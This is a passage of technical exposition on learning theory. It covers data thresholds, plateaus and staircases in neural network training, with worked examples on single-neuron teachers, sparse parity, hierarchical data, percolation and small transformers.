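The d inputs are independent Gaussian variables, the vectors w_i have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the noise has variance Δ. The learner knows the activation σ, the strengths v_i and the noise level, so it only has to find the vectors. It has unlimited computing time and averages its predictions over all possible vectors, weighted by their posterior probability, which gives the lowest average error any method can achieve.

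The case of a single neuron with strength 1 shows where the threshold comes from. Let q be the overlap between the true vector and one drawn from the posterior. When n is much larger than d, q is the value that maximizes

λ g(q) + q + ln(1 − q),  with λ = n/(dΔ)

Here λ is the signal-to-noise ratio, and g(q) = Σ u_j² q^j, where u_j is the degree-j Hermite coefficient of σ, scaled as before. The first term measures how well vectors with overlap q fit the data. The other two terms, together, are a penalty that reflects how few vectors have a large overlap. The penalty is about q²/2 when q is small and grows without limit as q approaches 1.

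The table gives the resulting overlap for three activations, each scaled to have variance 1. For z² − 1, the data determine the vector only up to its sign.

| λ | z | z² − 1 | z³ − 3z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3.0 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

For z, the gain is proportional to the overlap q and exceeds the quadratic penalty when q is small, so any amount of data gives some overlap. For z² − 1, the gain and penalty are both quadratic, and the overlap stays at zero until λ = 0.5, then grows continuously. For z³ − 3z, the gain is cubic, so the penalty always exceeds it when q is small. The gain from a large overlap first outweighs the penalty at λ = 1.46, where q jumps from 0 to about 0.65.

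Nguyen and Barbier found the same three patterns in simulations with 1,000 dimensions. ReLU had no threshold, |z| had a continuous one, and tanh with its linear part removed had a jump. These phase transitions occur as the sample size changes.

### A staircase in sample size

In a teacher with many neurons, the ones that the learner has not yet found act as extra noise. The signal-to-noise ratio of neuron i is

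n v_i² / (d(Δ + ε))

where ε is the learner's remaining error. The learner can recover neuron i only if this ratio exceeds a threshold that depends on the activation. As n grows, the neurons cross the threshold in order of strength, and each one makes the error drop. Each drop also lowers ε, which brings the remaining neurons closer to the threshold.

In one example, a teacher had 100 tanh neurons, with the strength of the i-th neuron proportional to i^(−0.3), so the strongest was four times as strong as the weakest. At a fixed noise level, learning the weakest would take 16 times as many examples as learning the strongest. The falling error reduces this ratio, and the calculated learning curve is a staircase of small drops.

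The linear part of tanh would remove the threshold for a single neuron but not for this network, because it gives information only about the weighted sum of all the teacher's vectors. Linear regression can estimate that sum without identifying the individual vectors. A quadratic part would matter more, and the theory excludes activations that have one, such as ReLU.

Several steps can merge into one when the teacher is deeper. For a teacher with two hidden layers, the calculation predicts that the learner finds none of the teacher's neurons until n is of order k₁d, where k₁ is the width of the first layer. The whole first layer and the strongest neurons of the second then become learnable at the same time.

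The derivation is heuristic and assumes, among other things, that the combined effect of the other neurons is Gaussian. The simulations match the predicted overlaps and errors. However, they started from the teacher's own vectors for every neuron predicted to be learnable, so they do not test how many neurons a learner could find from scratch.

### Detectable long before SGD finds it

A single neuron with activation z³ − 3z becomes detectable when the number of examples reaches about 1.46Δd, where Δ is the variance of the label noise and d is the dimension. For d = 1,000 and Δ = 40, that is about 58,000 examples. Without label noise, online SGD needs about d² examples, or one million. Noise of variance 40 makes the random part of each step's squared length about 40 times larger, which raises the total to roughly 40 million, ignoring constant factors. SGD would then need hundreds of times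 as many examples to find the neuron's weight vector as are needed to detect it.

The gap arises because SGD can only follow the gradient at its current weights. The Bayesian learner compares all vectors at once, including those with an overlap of 0.65, which fit the data better than the rest. SGD starts from an overlap of about 0.03, where the gradient towards the true vector is very weak. The function that determines q has a similar obstacle for z³ − 3z, a peak at q = 0 that is present for every value of λ, even when another peak is much higher.

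Part of the gap is specific to plain SGD. Bardone and Goldt (2024), in *Sliding Down the Stairs*, note that smoothing the loss can reduce the number of examples required from d^(p−1) to d^(p/2), where p is the information exponent. For p = 3 and d = 1,000, that is about 32 times fewer examples. The rest of the gap may affect every efficient algorithm. Nguyen and Barbier point out that with strong noise, learning a z³ − 3z neuron is equivalent to recovering a direction from a noisy d × d × d array. The known efficient methods for that problem need far more signal than the statistical limit.

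Squaring the label helps a lot with clean data but is less useful here. If one neuron contributes v·s to the label and the rest is noise, the neuron's contribution to the squared label includes v²s², which is much weaker than v·s when v is small.

The gap can be narrower in a wide network. If a teacher has d equally strong tanh neurons, each v_i² is 1/d, and the neurons become detectable at order d² examples. For online SGD at a fixed learning rate, Zhou and colleagues' formula gives about d^2.5/√(log d) examples. When d = 1,000, this is about 12 times as many, again ignoring constants.

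Practical training on a fixed dataset can also fall short of the limit. When Nguyen and Barbier trained students with Adam, the error followed the predicted powers of n over most of the range, but the students failed to learn the weakest features, about 5 percent of the total, even with the largest datasets. They could not tell whether this was because Adam has a higher threshold or because of the training settings.

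The fact that a network learns features from strongest to weakest is only weak evidence for data thresholds. Stronger features cross the threshold at smaller n, but they also produce larger gradients, so SGD would tend to learn them first even if all the features were detectable from the start.

### Correlated signals in the inputs

Changing the data can shorten the wait without changing the network. Bardone and Goldt trained networks to tell apart two classes of inputs. One class was plain Gaussian noise. The other differed from it along three directions:

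- along m, the average was different
- along u, the variance was larger
- along v, the inputs clustered around two values, with the same average and variance as in the first class

The difference along v first appears in fourth powers of the input, so p = 4 for this direction. In simulations with 128 dimensions and 512 hidden neurons, the network learned the three directions in that order, with long plateaus between them.

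The inputs of the second class depend on two hidden random variables. One, written r here (λ in Bardone and Goldt), sets the position along u. The other selects one of the two clusters along v. When the sign of r selected the cluster, the plateaus disappeared. The network began to use the non-Gaussian structure after about 10,000 steps, compared with at least a million when the variables were independent.

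For a single neuron, two equations explain most of the difference. Let a and b be its overlaps with u and v. While both are small, and leaving out minor terms,

da/dt = c₁a + c₂b,  db/dt = c₂a + c₃b³

The constant c₂ is zero if the hidden variables are independent and positive if they are positively correlated. When c₂ is positive, b grows in proportion to a, which rises exponentially, whereas when c₂ is zero, b grows only through its cube, which is a millionth at b = 0.01.

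At the best step size, a neuron finds both directions from about d log² d examples if the variables are correlated. With only the signal along v, it needs about d³ examples. The gap between correlated and independent variables is smaller when the step size is small enough for both proofs to apply. The neuron then needs about d² log² d examples if the variables are correlated and at least about d³ if they are independent. For d = 1,000, these are 48 million and a billion examples.

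As with a single direction, the initial signs matter, and the guarantee covers only the half of random starts in which the two overlaps have the same sign. The wide networks in the simulations did not have this problem.

Correlation also puts some information about v into the covariance of the inputs. At the signal strengths used in the simulations, the leading eigenvector of the covariance has an overlap of about 0.29 with v, compared with 0.09 for a random vector in 128 dimensions. To check whether the network used only this information, Bardone and Goldt tested it on Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance. Its error on these soon diverged from its error on the original inputs, so it had also learned the non-Gaussian structure. A plausible explanation is that the covariance gives some neurons a head start, which greatly shortens the search for the fourth-order signal.

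Tilting u towards v did not help when the hidden variables were independent. For a fixed dimension, a stronger correlation should shorten the wait gradually, so these experiments do not imply a critical correlation at which a step suddenly appears.

### Inputs with more variance along one direction

A spiked covariance has extra variance along one or a few directions. It can change the information exponent even if the target function stays the same. Take y = z³ − 3z, where z is the input along the relevant direction, and suppose z has variance 1 + s instead of 1. The average product of label and input is then

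⟨yz⟩ = 3(1 + s)² − 3(1 + s) = 3s(1 + s)

It is zero when s = 0 and 0.33 when s = 0.1. A neuron whose activation has a linear part, such as ReLU, therefore gets a gradient towards this direction from the start. The exponent falls from 3 to 1, and the number of examples needed falls from order d² to order d, though the constant factor grows as s shrinks.

Bardone and Goldt tested a related change with a target that summed degree-1, degree-2 and degree-4 functions of three directions. Correlating the inputs along the degree-2 and degree-4 directions sped up learning of the degree-4 direction. The covariance they report makes those two projections perfectly correlated if the directions are at right angles, so the simulation supports the mechanism but does not show how much a moderate correlation would help. Adding the product of the two projections to the target also sped up learning, as the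 leap theory predicts.

Extra variance also has a detection threshold. If the variance along u is 1 + β, then in the limit of large d and n, the leading eigenvector of the sample covariance overlaps with u only when β exceeds √(d/n). With 1,000 dimensions and 4,000 examples, β must exceed 0.5. Statisticians call this phase transition the BBP transition. It can be crossed by changing the data to increase β at a fixed sample size, or by drawing more examples with β fixed.

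### A phase diagram for sparse parity

In *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the parity of 4 out of 35 inputs and mapped the final test error against the number of training examples and the amount of Gaussian noise added during training. The labels contained no errors. The training algorithm was full-batch gradient descent with weight decay, and with the added noise it draws weights from a Bayesian posterior in the long run.

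Enlarging the dataset or reducing the training noise moved networks across a sharp boundary from high to low error. The boundary had a kink at a noise strength of about 0.05, where moderate noise reduced the number of examples the network needed.

Below the boundary, weight decay and noise keep the weights spread evenly over all directions. Above it, the data's influence is strong enough to align some neurons with the parity. These neurons then get larger updates and put more weight on the four relevant inputs, which strengthens their alignment further. In a network of 512 neurons, only nine correlated strongly with the target after the transition.

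A simple theory in which each neuron responds to the average of all the others predicts roughly when learning starts, but underestimates how sharply the error then falls. Göring and colleagues added a separate weight variance for each input, which allows larger weights on the relevant inputs. This version closely matched the boundary where learning starts. With unlimited data and a slight initial preference for the relevant inputs, it predicts that the critical noise variance does not depend on the number of inputs, d. The simpler theory predicts a critical variance smaller by a factor of order √d, which is about 6 for 35 inputs.

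On the same data, the theory for an infinitely wide network with fixed features predicts smooth improvement with no transition. The threshold therefore depends on the learner as well as the data. The diagram describes only the end of training, so it does not predict how long SGD would stay on a plateau.

### Thresholds in hierarchical data

Some data have structure at several levels. In text, letters form words and words form sentences. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) introduced the random hierarchy model to study how networks learn such structure. A class label produces a string of s symbols by one of m randomly chosen rules. Each symbol then produces s more in the same way, so the input has s^L symbols after L levels. The network receives only the last level and is trained to predict the label.

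Strings that come from the same higher-level symbol are synonyms, and they have the same correlation with the label. A network that detects this can treat them as one symbol, which reduces the problem by a level. In a small dataset, however, chance fluctuations hide the correlations. According to *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (2024), the correlations exceed the sampling noise at about

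n_c m^L

examples, where n_c is the number of classes. Deep networks start to solve the task at about the same dataset size, and a hierarchical representation forms inside them.

With ten classes, ten rules per symbol, pairs of symbols and three levels, this threshold is 10,000 examples. For shallow networks, *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) gives a conjectured scaling of m^(s^L), which is 100 million examples in this case. Both scalings began as conjectures based on experiments and heuristic arguments.

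Even deep networks need a number of examples exponential in the input length if the rules are designed so that synonyms have no correlation with the label. This result is stronger evidence for a data threshold than a sudden drop in one training run, because it comes from changing the structure that is supposed to cause the threshold.

Classification has one main transition, but networks that generate data can show several stages. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) trained diffusion models, which learn to restore corrupted data, on sentences from the same kind of grammar. As the number of distinct training sentences grew, the models learned the local rules first and the higher-level ones later, and the symbols in their output became correlated over longer distances. The experiments included both repeated training on a fixed dataset and online training. With a fixed dataset, no new examples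 arrive during the run that could explain a new level, so the dependence on dataset size suggests that each level has its own threshold.

### Percolation in a formal language

Percolation theory describes how isolated links join into a large connected network. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) used it to predict when a transformer generalizes about which words go together. They trained the model online on an artificial language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. A sentence could link an entity only to properties of its own class, and only to 15 percent of those.

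If the model has seen that "man" and "lawyer" share some properties, it can infer that other properties of one may apply to the other. Such inferences spread only if the observed pairs form long chains. Suppose the model has seen a random fraction f of all pairs between E entities and K properties. Each entity then has about fK observed properties, and each property is paired with about fE entities, so going from an entity to its properties and then to the other entities that share them reaches about f²EK entities. The chains keep growing when this number exceeds 1, which requires about √(EK) observed pairs.

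Training had three stages. The model learned the grammar within about 100 iterations. At about 1,000 iterations, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects fit together, and the loss dropped sharply. It barely improved on descriptive properties until about 10,000 iterations, then improved steadily with the logarithm of training time.

Lubana and colleagues then changed only the number of descriptive properties, K. The first two transitions did not move, but the time to the third grew in proportion to √K, as percolation predicts, so quadrupling the number of properties doubled it. Percolation also predicts that the largest cluster grows continuously from the threshold, which fits the change of slope better than a jump in cluster size would.

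The experiments match percolation theory more in how the transition moves than in where it occurs. For the original language, √(EK) is about 4,000 pairs, out of the 243,000 the language allows. The experiments did not establish that the model had learned about 4,000 pairs when it began to generalize. Percolation also does not explain the sharp drop in the loss at 1,000 iterations, because that drop did not depend on K.

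Performance scaled differently on a separate task, putting scrambled sentences back in order. For descriptive sentences, the point at which the model began to succeed scaled as K^1.5, and the exponent rose to almost 2 when the language had twice as many entities. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for these exponents, but they suspect that the model also has to learn a procedure for unscrambling, which would add a delay that percolation does not account for.

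### Superposition with a fixed number of examples

The toy model of superposition allows a direct comparison between steps in training time and steps in sample size. For six inputs and two hidden numbers, Chen and colleagues sampled from the Bayesian posterior at many dataset sizes. The hexagon became more probable than the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples. Their formula predicts this change near 600. Without its constant terms, it would predict about 445, so these terms matter at such small sample sizes.

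Chen and colleagues then trained networks by SGD on a fixed set of 1,000 examples. The posterior already favours the hexagon at this size, but the networks still moved through a series of plateaus. Many began near arrangements with four arrows, and some went on to the pentagon and then to the version with a constant sixth output. They did not observe any network move from the pentagon to the hexagon. SGD can therefore produce a staircase with a fixed amount of data, and it can miss a transition that the posterior makes.

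Each drop in the loss during training came with a rise in the estimated complexity of the solution, as in a Bayesian transition. The analysis suggested that a matching Bayesian transition exists for all but two of the observed types of transition, and it was inconclusive for those two. The plateaus that appeared depended partly on the starting points. Chen and colleagues began one set of runs near a four-arrow arrangement and another at samples from the posterior for 100 examples.

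These experiments do not test the effect of feature sparsity, because they always had exactly one active input at a time. Guo and colleagues varied the number of active features, but only in converged networks, so it is unclear whether crossing their critical width would add or remove a plateau during training.

### Which staircases need a threshold

Gradient flow on the average loss is a limiting case with unlimited data. Every feature is detectable from the start, yet the linear networks and attention heads described earlier still learn in steps. Symmetric plateaus and the waits caused by large leaps also occur under gradient flow. These staircases do not require a threshold in the data, although the data affect the length and order of the steps through singular values, variances and missing terms.

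A Bayes-optimal learner can have a staircase only if the data has thresholds. The learner has no training time, so each step must come from a change in what can be inferred from the examples. The result is similar for networks trained on random hierarchies, because the dataset size at which they succeed depends on the strength of correlations in the data. The evidence from percolation is weaker, because the model was trained online and only one of its transitions moved as the theory predicts.

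A practical test is to train networks on fixed datasets of increasing size, each for as long as possible, and plot the final error against dataset size. If a step appears only during training and the final error falls smoothly with dataset size, slow optimization is the likely cause. A step that remains in the final error suggests a threshold in sample size, but the run may also have stopped on a plateau that longer training would have ended. Even a real threshold may occur only for one kind of network, as the sparse parity results show. Attributing it to the data alone requires a comparison with the Bayes-optimal limit, which can be calculated only if the distribution that produced the data is known.

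## Sparse parity experiments: what changes while the loss is flat

In the sparse parity problem, the label is the product of k unknown coordinates among n random signs, where n is the dimension that earlier sections called d. The target is a single product, so its leap is k and a network has no easier term to learn first. This causes a long plateau, which is why parity has become a standard test of what a network does while its loss is flat.

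### Why a near miss looks like a random guess

Suppose the label is x₁x₂x₃ and the learner guesses x₁x₂x₄. The product of the guess and the label is x₃x₄, because x₁² and x₂² both equal 1. The average of x₃x₄ is zero, so the guess matches the label exactly half the time, although two of its three coordinates are right. With any wrong subset, the shared coordinates cancel and at least one other remains, so the correlation with the label is also zero.

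A few examples are still enough to identify the subset. With n = 50 and k = 3 there are 19,600 possible subsets, and a wrong one matches each label with probability ½. After 20 examples, the expected number of wrong subsets that match every label is 0.02. In general, about k log n examples are enough for a learner with time to check every subset.

Gradient methods use averages over examples, which reveal much less than the examples themselves. In the statistical query model, the learner chooses a function of the input and label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives its average to within τ. The squared correlations of such a function with all the parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can change the average by more than τ. For every other parity, the learner may receive the same answer as for random labels. Each query therefore rules out only a few parities, and at a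 fixed τ the learner needs on the order of n^k queries.

The limit doesn't apply to every algorithm. If the signs are written as bits, each example becomes a linear equation, and Gaussian elimination can find the subset from about n examples in about n³ operations. This method fails when some labels are wrong, and researchers believe that every algorithm then needs a number of steps that grows as n raised to a power proportional to k. Such limits are only a guide to SGD. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, they apply most cleanly to gradient descent on the average loss with added noise.

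### Fifteen networks that find the subset

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained 15 kinds of network on sparse parity by online SGD. Six were ordinary two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons and either ReLU or z^k activations. Eight used zigzag, polynomial or sine activations, which let even a single neuron compute a parity. The last multiplied together k weighted sums of the inputs.

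The experiments covered n = 10, 20 and 30, k from 2 to 4, batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three loss functions and three initial weight distributions. For every combination, at least 5 of 25 trials reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps at one or more of four learning rates. In most cases the error stayed near 50 percent for a long time and then fell quickly. Transformers, and two-layer networks barely wide enough to represent the parity, also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16.

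Five successes out of 25 at the best learning rate is a lenient standard. The largest of these problems also has only 27,405 possible subsets, fewer than the 100,000 steps allowed. Success therefore doesn't rule out the possibility that SGD moves at random until it finds the answer.

### Evidence against random search

The way learning time scales is one reason to doubt that the networks learn by random search. They learned faster when k was smaller, and on small problems the time grew as a power of n that increased with k, even though nothing in the networks or their initial weights favours functions of few coordinates. A search over all subsets of 30 coordinates would have about a billion candidates.

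The timing of individual runs is stronger evidence. A random search has the same chance of success at every step, so about 7 percent of runs, or roughly 67,000 in a million, should finish within a tenth of the median time. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials and saw no successes near the start.

Training runs that started from the same initial weights but used different random examples took similar times to converge, whereas runs from different initial weights took very different times. If noise in the examples drove a random search, the choice of examples would affect convergence time more.

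Varying the network's width is another test, because more neurons would find the answer sooner if each searched independently. Barak and colleagues varied the width from 1 to 3 million neurons, with k = 3 and n from 30 to 50. Beyond a certain width, the typical time to find the answer stopped falling, and extra neurons mainly made very slow runs rarer.

The networks could still find the subset when 49 percent of the labels were flipped at random, so they weren't performing Gaussian elimination either. Together, the results are strong evidence that SGD accumulates something useful during the plateau, but they don't identify what it is.

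### The signal in the first gradient

The average gradient already points to the correct subset before training starts. Take one neuron, σ(w·x), and let the loss be minus the product of its output and the label y. The average gradient for weight w_i is

−⟨y x_i σ′(w·x)⟩

As in the earlier example of x₁x₂x₃, multiplying y by a relevant coordinate leaves a product of k − 1 coordinates, while multiplying it by an irrelevant one gives a product of k + 1. Each entry of the gradient is therefore, up to sign, the correlation of σ′(w·x) with the corresponding product.

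Mathematicians call such a correlation a Fourier coefficient. Barak and colleagues say that a function has a Fourier gap of γ if every coefficient for the shorter products exceeds every coefficient for the longer products by at least γ in absolute value. When σ′(w·x) has such a gap, the k largest entries of the average gradient identify the subset.

For a ReLU neuron whose weights all equal 1, σ′ is 1 when most inputs are +1, and 0 otherwise. This is a majority vote, whose Fourier coefficients have an exact formula. With n = 51 and k = 4, the formula gives a gradient of size 0.00115 for each relevant weight and 0.00007 for each irrelevant one.

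The relevant entries are 16 times larger than the irrelevant ones, but both are smaller than the noise in a single example, which contributes 0, +1 or −1 to each entry with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Reducing the standard error to a third of the gap takes about 4 million examples, while a search through all 249,900 subsets could find the correct one from about 30. In general, the gap is of order n^(−(k−1)/2), so identifying the subset from the gradient takes about n^(k−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors. Abbe and colleagues conjectured that online SGD needs the same power of n to learn a target with leap k.

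Barak and colleagues used the gap to prove that a two-layer ReLU network can learn any parity with even k. The proof requires initial weights of +1 or −1 and batches of order n^k log n examples. The correct coordinates emerge after one step on such a batch, and training then changes only the output weights.

The proof shows that the signal exists, but it treats the whole search as one step and doesn't cover the small batches that worked in the experiments. Exact calculations for n = 15 suggest that the signal also exists for ordinary initial weights, since Gaussian and uniform weights often gave gaps comparable to that of the majority vote.

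### Progress in the weights

With small batches, SGD can add up the same signal over many steps. While the weights are close to their starting values, each one follows a random walk with a slight drift. After t examples, the total drift is proportional to t and the noise to √t. In the example with n = 51, the drift of a relevant weight exceeds the noise after about 380,000 examples. The learning rate scales the drift and the noise equally, so it doesn't change this number while the approximation holds.

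Barak and colleagues plotted the weights during training and found that the relevant weights grew gradually while the loss was flat. The loss began to fall only once these weights were larger than all the irrelevant ones.

To summarize this growth in one number, they used the largest change in any weight since the start of training,

max over i of |w_i(t) − w_i(0)|

An experimenter can calculate this quantity without knowing the subset. It grew clearly differently from random walks without drift, even while the loss and accuracy did not improve. The Fourier gap also grew during the training of a single sine neuron. The theory doesn't explain that growth, because it treats the average gradient as fixed at its initial value.

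The largest weight change is one example of what Barak and colleagues call a hidden progress measure, which is any quantity that depends on the state of training and helps predict how much time remains. This definition is weak enough that a program checking subsets in a fixed order also has a progress measure, its position in the list, although it has no partial knowledge of the answer. The evidence that the network learns features gradually comes specifically from the growth of the relevant weights.

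### A network that spends most of its time near 50 percent error

Barak and colleagues proved that a long wait must occur in a simplified network. They divided the n inputs into k equal groups, with one relevant coordinate in each. The network takes a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the sums. They trained it by gradient flow on the average of the loss above.

The average gradient on the irrelevant weights is zero, so those weights never change. If every weight starts at 1, all the relevant weights have the same value v, which follows

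dv/dt = v^(k−1)

For k = 3 this is the equation for the heads in linear attention, and v becomes infinite at t = 1. The error stays near 50 percent until v is comparable to √(n/k), the typical size of the irrelevant part of each sum. The table gives the fraction of the total time that passes before the error falls to 49 percent, estimated with a Gaussian approximation.

| k | 100 inputs per group | 10,000 inputs per group |
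|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 70% | 97% |
| 4 | 96% | 99.96% |

The theorem covers k ≥ 3. The share of time left after the error reaches 49 percent is at most of order (n/k)^(1−k/2), so it approaches zero as the groups grow, though slowly for k = 3.

The result concerns classification error, while the loss in this model is −v^k, which falls throughout training and has no lower bound. The delay comes entirely from weights that have to grow together, and noise can lengthen it in online SGD.

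### Exceptions

Some networks learn parity without a plateau, even though a wrong subset always has zero correlation with the label. When the activation was z^k and the network had 100 or 1,000 neurons, the error could fall almost in a straight line from the start. It fell faster with more neurons and larger batches. With ReLU networks, the error dropped sharply at every batch size, and Barak and colleagues don't know why the two activations behave so differently.

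At a constant learning rate, the exponent of n increased as n grew, so the favourable scaling measured for n up to 30 cannot be extrapolated to larger problems. Barak and colleagues suspect that the weights drift away from their starting point before SGD has processed enough examples to detect the original signal. The increase is further evidence that SGD is not performing an exhaustive random search, whose scaling would not worsen in this way.

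The Fourier gap of a single neuron also can't explain every success. In a three-layer network with activation z², the activation's derivative in the first layer is linear, so it has no correlation with the products of three or five coordinates that matter when k = 4. Training the first layer alone therefore gives no signal. But when Barak and colleagues trained all the layers together, the signal reached the first layer through the later ones, and every run with n up to 30 succeeded within 20,000 steps.

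Networks can also learn parity from a fixed training set much smaller than n^k. A ReLU network with 100 neurons and suitable weight decay did so after a long delay, as in grokking. It had all its data from the beginning, so the delay reflects the time it needed to find the right features.

### Changing the optimizer

In *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025) shortened this delay by changing only the update rule. They took the singular value decomposition of the hidden layer's gradient matrix, G = UΣVᵀ, and replaced every nonzero singular value with 1. The update becomes UVᵀ, so weak directions in the gradient change the weights as much as strong ones.

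The experiments used two-layer ReLU networks with n = 400, 100 and 50 for k = 2, 3 and 4 respectively. With the new rule, test accuracy rose after a few epochs (passes through the training set), while ordinary SGD took far longer. The runs reused a fixed dataset, so they don't show that the rule reduces the number of fresh examples needed in online training. Each step of the new rule also requires more computation. But the length of the delay clearly depends on the optimizer as well as on n and k.

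Kumar (2026), in *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, studied the same kind of step, called a polar update, on a different task. It is an idealized version of Muon, an optimizer that developers use to train language models. The teacher was a sum of r ReLU neurons with perpendicular weight vectors. To find out which directions the student uses, Kumar calculated the matrix

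average over inputs x of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the student's output with respect to its input. The leading eigenvectors are the input directions to which the output is most sensitive. If the top r span the same space as the teacher's weight vectors, the student has found the teacher's features.

Kumar proved that a student network's top r directions can match the teacher's well before the loss drops. The theorem covers an infinitely wide ReLU student trained on unlimited data with Gaussian inputs. The output weights are small and fixed, except for a constant term that is refitted at each step. The hidden weights start large compared with the step size, by a ratio κ. The top r directions match exactly after at most about 0.1κ steps, when the loss is still within 1 percent of its initial value. The loss later falls by at least 3 percent of the label variance.

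For κ = 1,000 and a plateau of at least 1,000 steps, the student learns the features by step 100. If the output weights are as large as the plateau condition allows, the loss takes about 12,000 steps to fall by the stated amount. These numbers are only illustrative, because the theorem requires κ to be above one threshold and the output weights to be below another, but doesn't give explicit values for either.

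The small output weights cause the separation. They limit how much the hidden weights can affect the prediction and also shrink the hidden weights' gradients. A polar update ignores the gradient's overall size, so the hidden weights still move at full speed. The prediction changes appreciably only after the hidden weights have grown enough to compensate for the small output weights.

This plateau differs in kind from the one in sparse parity. The ReLU teacher has a linear part, which gives a signal from the start, and the theorem's setting has no sampling noise. The theorem shows that features can form while the loss is flat, but it doesn't cover how SGD finds a parity.

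Kumar's experiments used finite networks, fixed training sets and large steps. The loss rose and fell on alternate steps because updates of fixed length overshoot the minimum. For example, with the loss μz² and updates of length η, z can jump between η/2 and −η/2 forever, with the loss fixed at μη²/4. Ordinary gradient descent with a suitable step size would reach zero, so this kind of plateau comes from the optimizer and can occur without a threshold in the data.

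The loss, averaged over pairs of steps, could stay flat or rise for thousands of steps while the features improved. In 29 of 33 teacher configurations, the worst-matched direction was still improving in the second half of training, while in the other four it had settled by then. But some students never learned all the features. In the three ReLU configurations with at least 16 teacher neurons, the squared cosine for the worst-matched direction ended below 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match.

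To check whether the learned directions were useful, Kumar restricted the hidden weights to the student's own leading directions and refitted the output weights. In the six clearest ReLU configurations, the original training loss was 5 to 11 times higher than the loss after refitting. Restricting the hidden weights also changes the hidden features, so the output weights may not account for all of the excess loss.

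A more direct test of the cause froze every layer after the first in deep residual networks. The loss stayed within 5 percent in almost all runs, while the squared cosine for the worst-matched direction rose by 0.38 to 0.53. Freezing the later layers during a run started the plateau, and unfreezing them ended it.

When gradient descent or Adam trained the first layer instead, the loss fell. Momentum and the approximation that Muon uses in practice also disrupted the effect in deep networks. The experiments therefore don't show that features form during a typical plateau in Muon training, let alone with other optimizers.

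### Flat curves without progress

A network can also stay on a plateau without getting any closer to the target, as happens with the oscillating targets that Barzilai and Shamir studied. For sin(u·x), where u is an unknown vector of length √d in d dimensions, a neuron's average gradient is exponentially small in d unless the neuron is already well aligned with u. For large d, two-layer networks trained by online SGD keep an overlap with u of about 1/√d for at least e^(d^(1/3)) steps, with high probability. Almost all of the weights' movement during this time comes from noise.

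Two other papers describe similar failures. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) compares a network's initial gradient on the target with its gradient on random labels. It proves that, under certain conditions, gradient descent with added noise fails to learn the target if the two gradients are too similar. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) treats gradients as statistical queries and finds a critical value for a measure of the network's initial width. Below that value, different targets can all produce gradients of zero, so training cannot move the network toward the right one. A tanh network with a number of neurons proportional to k can represent a sparse parity, but training won't necessarily find that solution.

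Neither a flat loss nor moving weights can therefore show whether a network is making progress. Training the same network on random labels gives a baseline for how far noise alone moves the weights. Refitting the output layer and testing it on new examples is a more direct check, because an improvement means the hidden features already help prediction. A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because in the simplified parity network the relevant weights can grow tenfold while the error stays above 49 percent, and rescaling the output would not reduce that error.

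## Experiments on small transformers

A transformer has to learn which tokens to use as well as what to compute from them. It represents each token as a vector of numbers. At each position, an attention head gives a score to every token it can read. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The head then outputs a weighted average of the tokens' vectors. Before training, the scores are nearly equal, so each of T tokens gets a weight of about 1/T. If the answer depends on a single token, that token's signal is initially about T times weaker than when the head reads only that token.

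### One relevant token

Zucchet and colleagues analysed this search in a model with a single attention step. Each token is a random vector whose d coordinates have variance 1/d, and the correct answer is the last token multiplied by a fixed matrix W*. The model averages the tokens using its attention weights and multiplies the result by a matrix W. It learns W and the T attention scores, which do not depend on the tokens' contents.

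If W starts at zero and the scores start equal, gradient flow changes only two numbers. One is w, the size of W along W*, and the other is a, the lead of the relevant token's score over the rest. For long sequences, and while w and a are small,

dw/dt = (1 + a) / (T√d),  da/dt = w / (T√d)

At the start, w grows very slowly because the relevant token has so little weight, and a does not grow at all because w is zero. Once w has grown a little, attending to the right token lowers the loss, so a starts to rise. That strengthens the gradient on w, and the two then speed each other up. The loss falls by a fraction ε after a time of about

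t ≈ ½ T√d ln(2εT√d)

The plateau lengths that Zucchet and colleagues measured in simulations of this model fit 1.51 T^0.99 d^0.49, which has almost the same powers of T and d but no logarithm. The softmax accounts for the difference. The weight on the relevant token is about e^a/T, which rises much faster than (1 + a)/T once a is above 1. With e^a in place of 1 + a, the equations become

dw/dt = e^a / (T√d),  da/dt = w e^a / (T√d)

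Dividing one by the other gives a = w²/2, so the time for w to take off is T√d times the integral of e^(−w²/2) from zero to infinity, or about 1.25 T√d. For T = 4,096 and d = 64, this is 41,000 time units, and the fit gives 44,000. The formula with the logarithm gives 178,000 at ε = 0.8, the drop used to mark the end of the plateau in the simulations. Apart from the logarithm, that formula gives the correct scaling, but it overstates the plateau's length about fourfold.

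The reduction to two numbers also remains accurate when its assumptions are not met. With T and d both set to 256, random initial weights, and SGD on batches of 32, the loss and the attention weight closely followed the reduced equations.

### The same task in a transformer

Zucchet and colleagues then trained standard transformers without layer normalization, a step that rescales the activations. The relevant token appeared at a random position in each sequence and was marked by an extra coordinate. The plateau and the sudden drop remained, but the powers changed.

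| Model | Training | Power of d | Power of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model | Gradient flow | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 1 head | SGD | 1.44 | 1.07 |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 1 head | Adam | 1.31 | 0.57 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 4 heads | Adam | 1.29 | 0.80 |

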